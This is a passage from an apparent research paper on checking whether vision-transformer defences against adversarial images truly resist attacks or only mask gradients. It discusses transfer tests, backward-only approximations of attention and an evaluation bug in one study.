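where $D$ is the set of pixels at which $u$ and $g$ have different signs. If those pixels hold 5% of the total gradient, ignoring the attention-weight path costs the attacker 10% of the expected gain. A plain count could be misleading, since the signs may differ mostly where the gradient is tiny. The measurement takes two backward passes per image. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the relative size of the paths within single heads, and none of the studies discussed above reports how often the signs at the pixels change.

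When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacks worked much better. Like Jain and Dutta, they then had to determine whether the part they had changed was making the model robust or masking its gradient. They tested the adversarial images made against the altered model on the original defence. Its accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% under PGD aimed directly at the defence, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient. Jain and Dutta report no equivalent test for attention scores.

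A positive result would be strong evidence of masked gradients, but a negative one would not show that the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a component in both the forward and backward pass sometimes failed completely, even though replacing it only in the backward pass broke the defence. For attention, the backward-only version would keep the original scores in the forward pass and use the gradients of a softer softmax in the backward pass. The choice of approximation matters, since the approximate backward pass that Mahmood and colleagues used to check for masking in self-attention did much worse than PGD.

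The evaluation also needs checking. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that allowed changes to the images of up to ten times the permitted size. They now save the finished images and measure them with a separate program that runs only the original defence. The same precaution would be useful for attacks computed on a rescaled transformer, because it is easy to test the wrong model by mistake.
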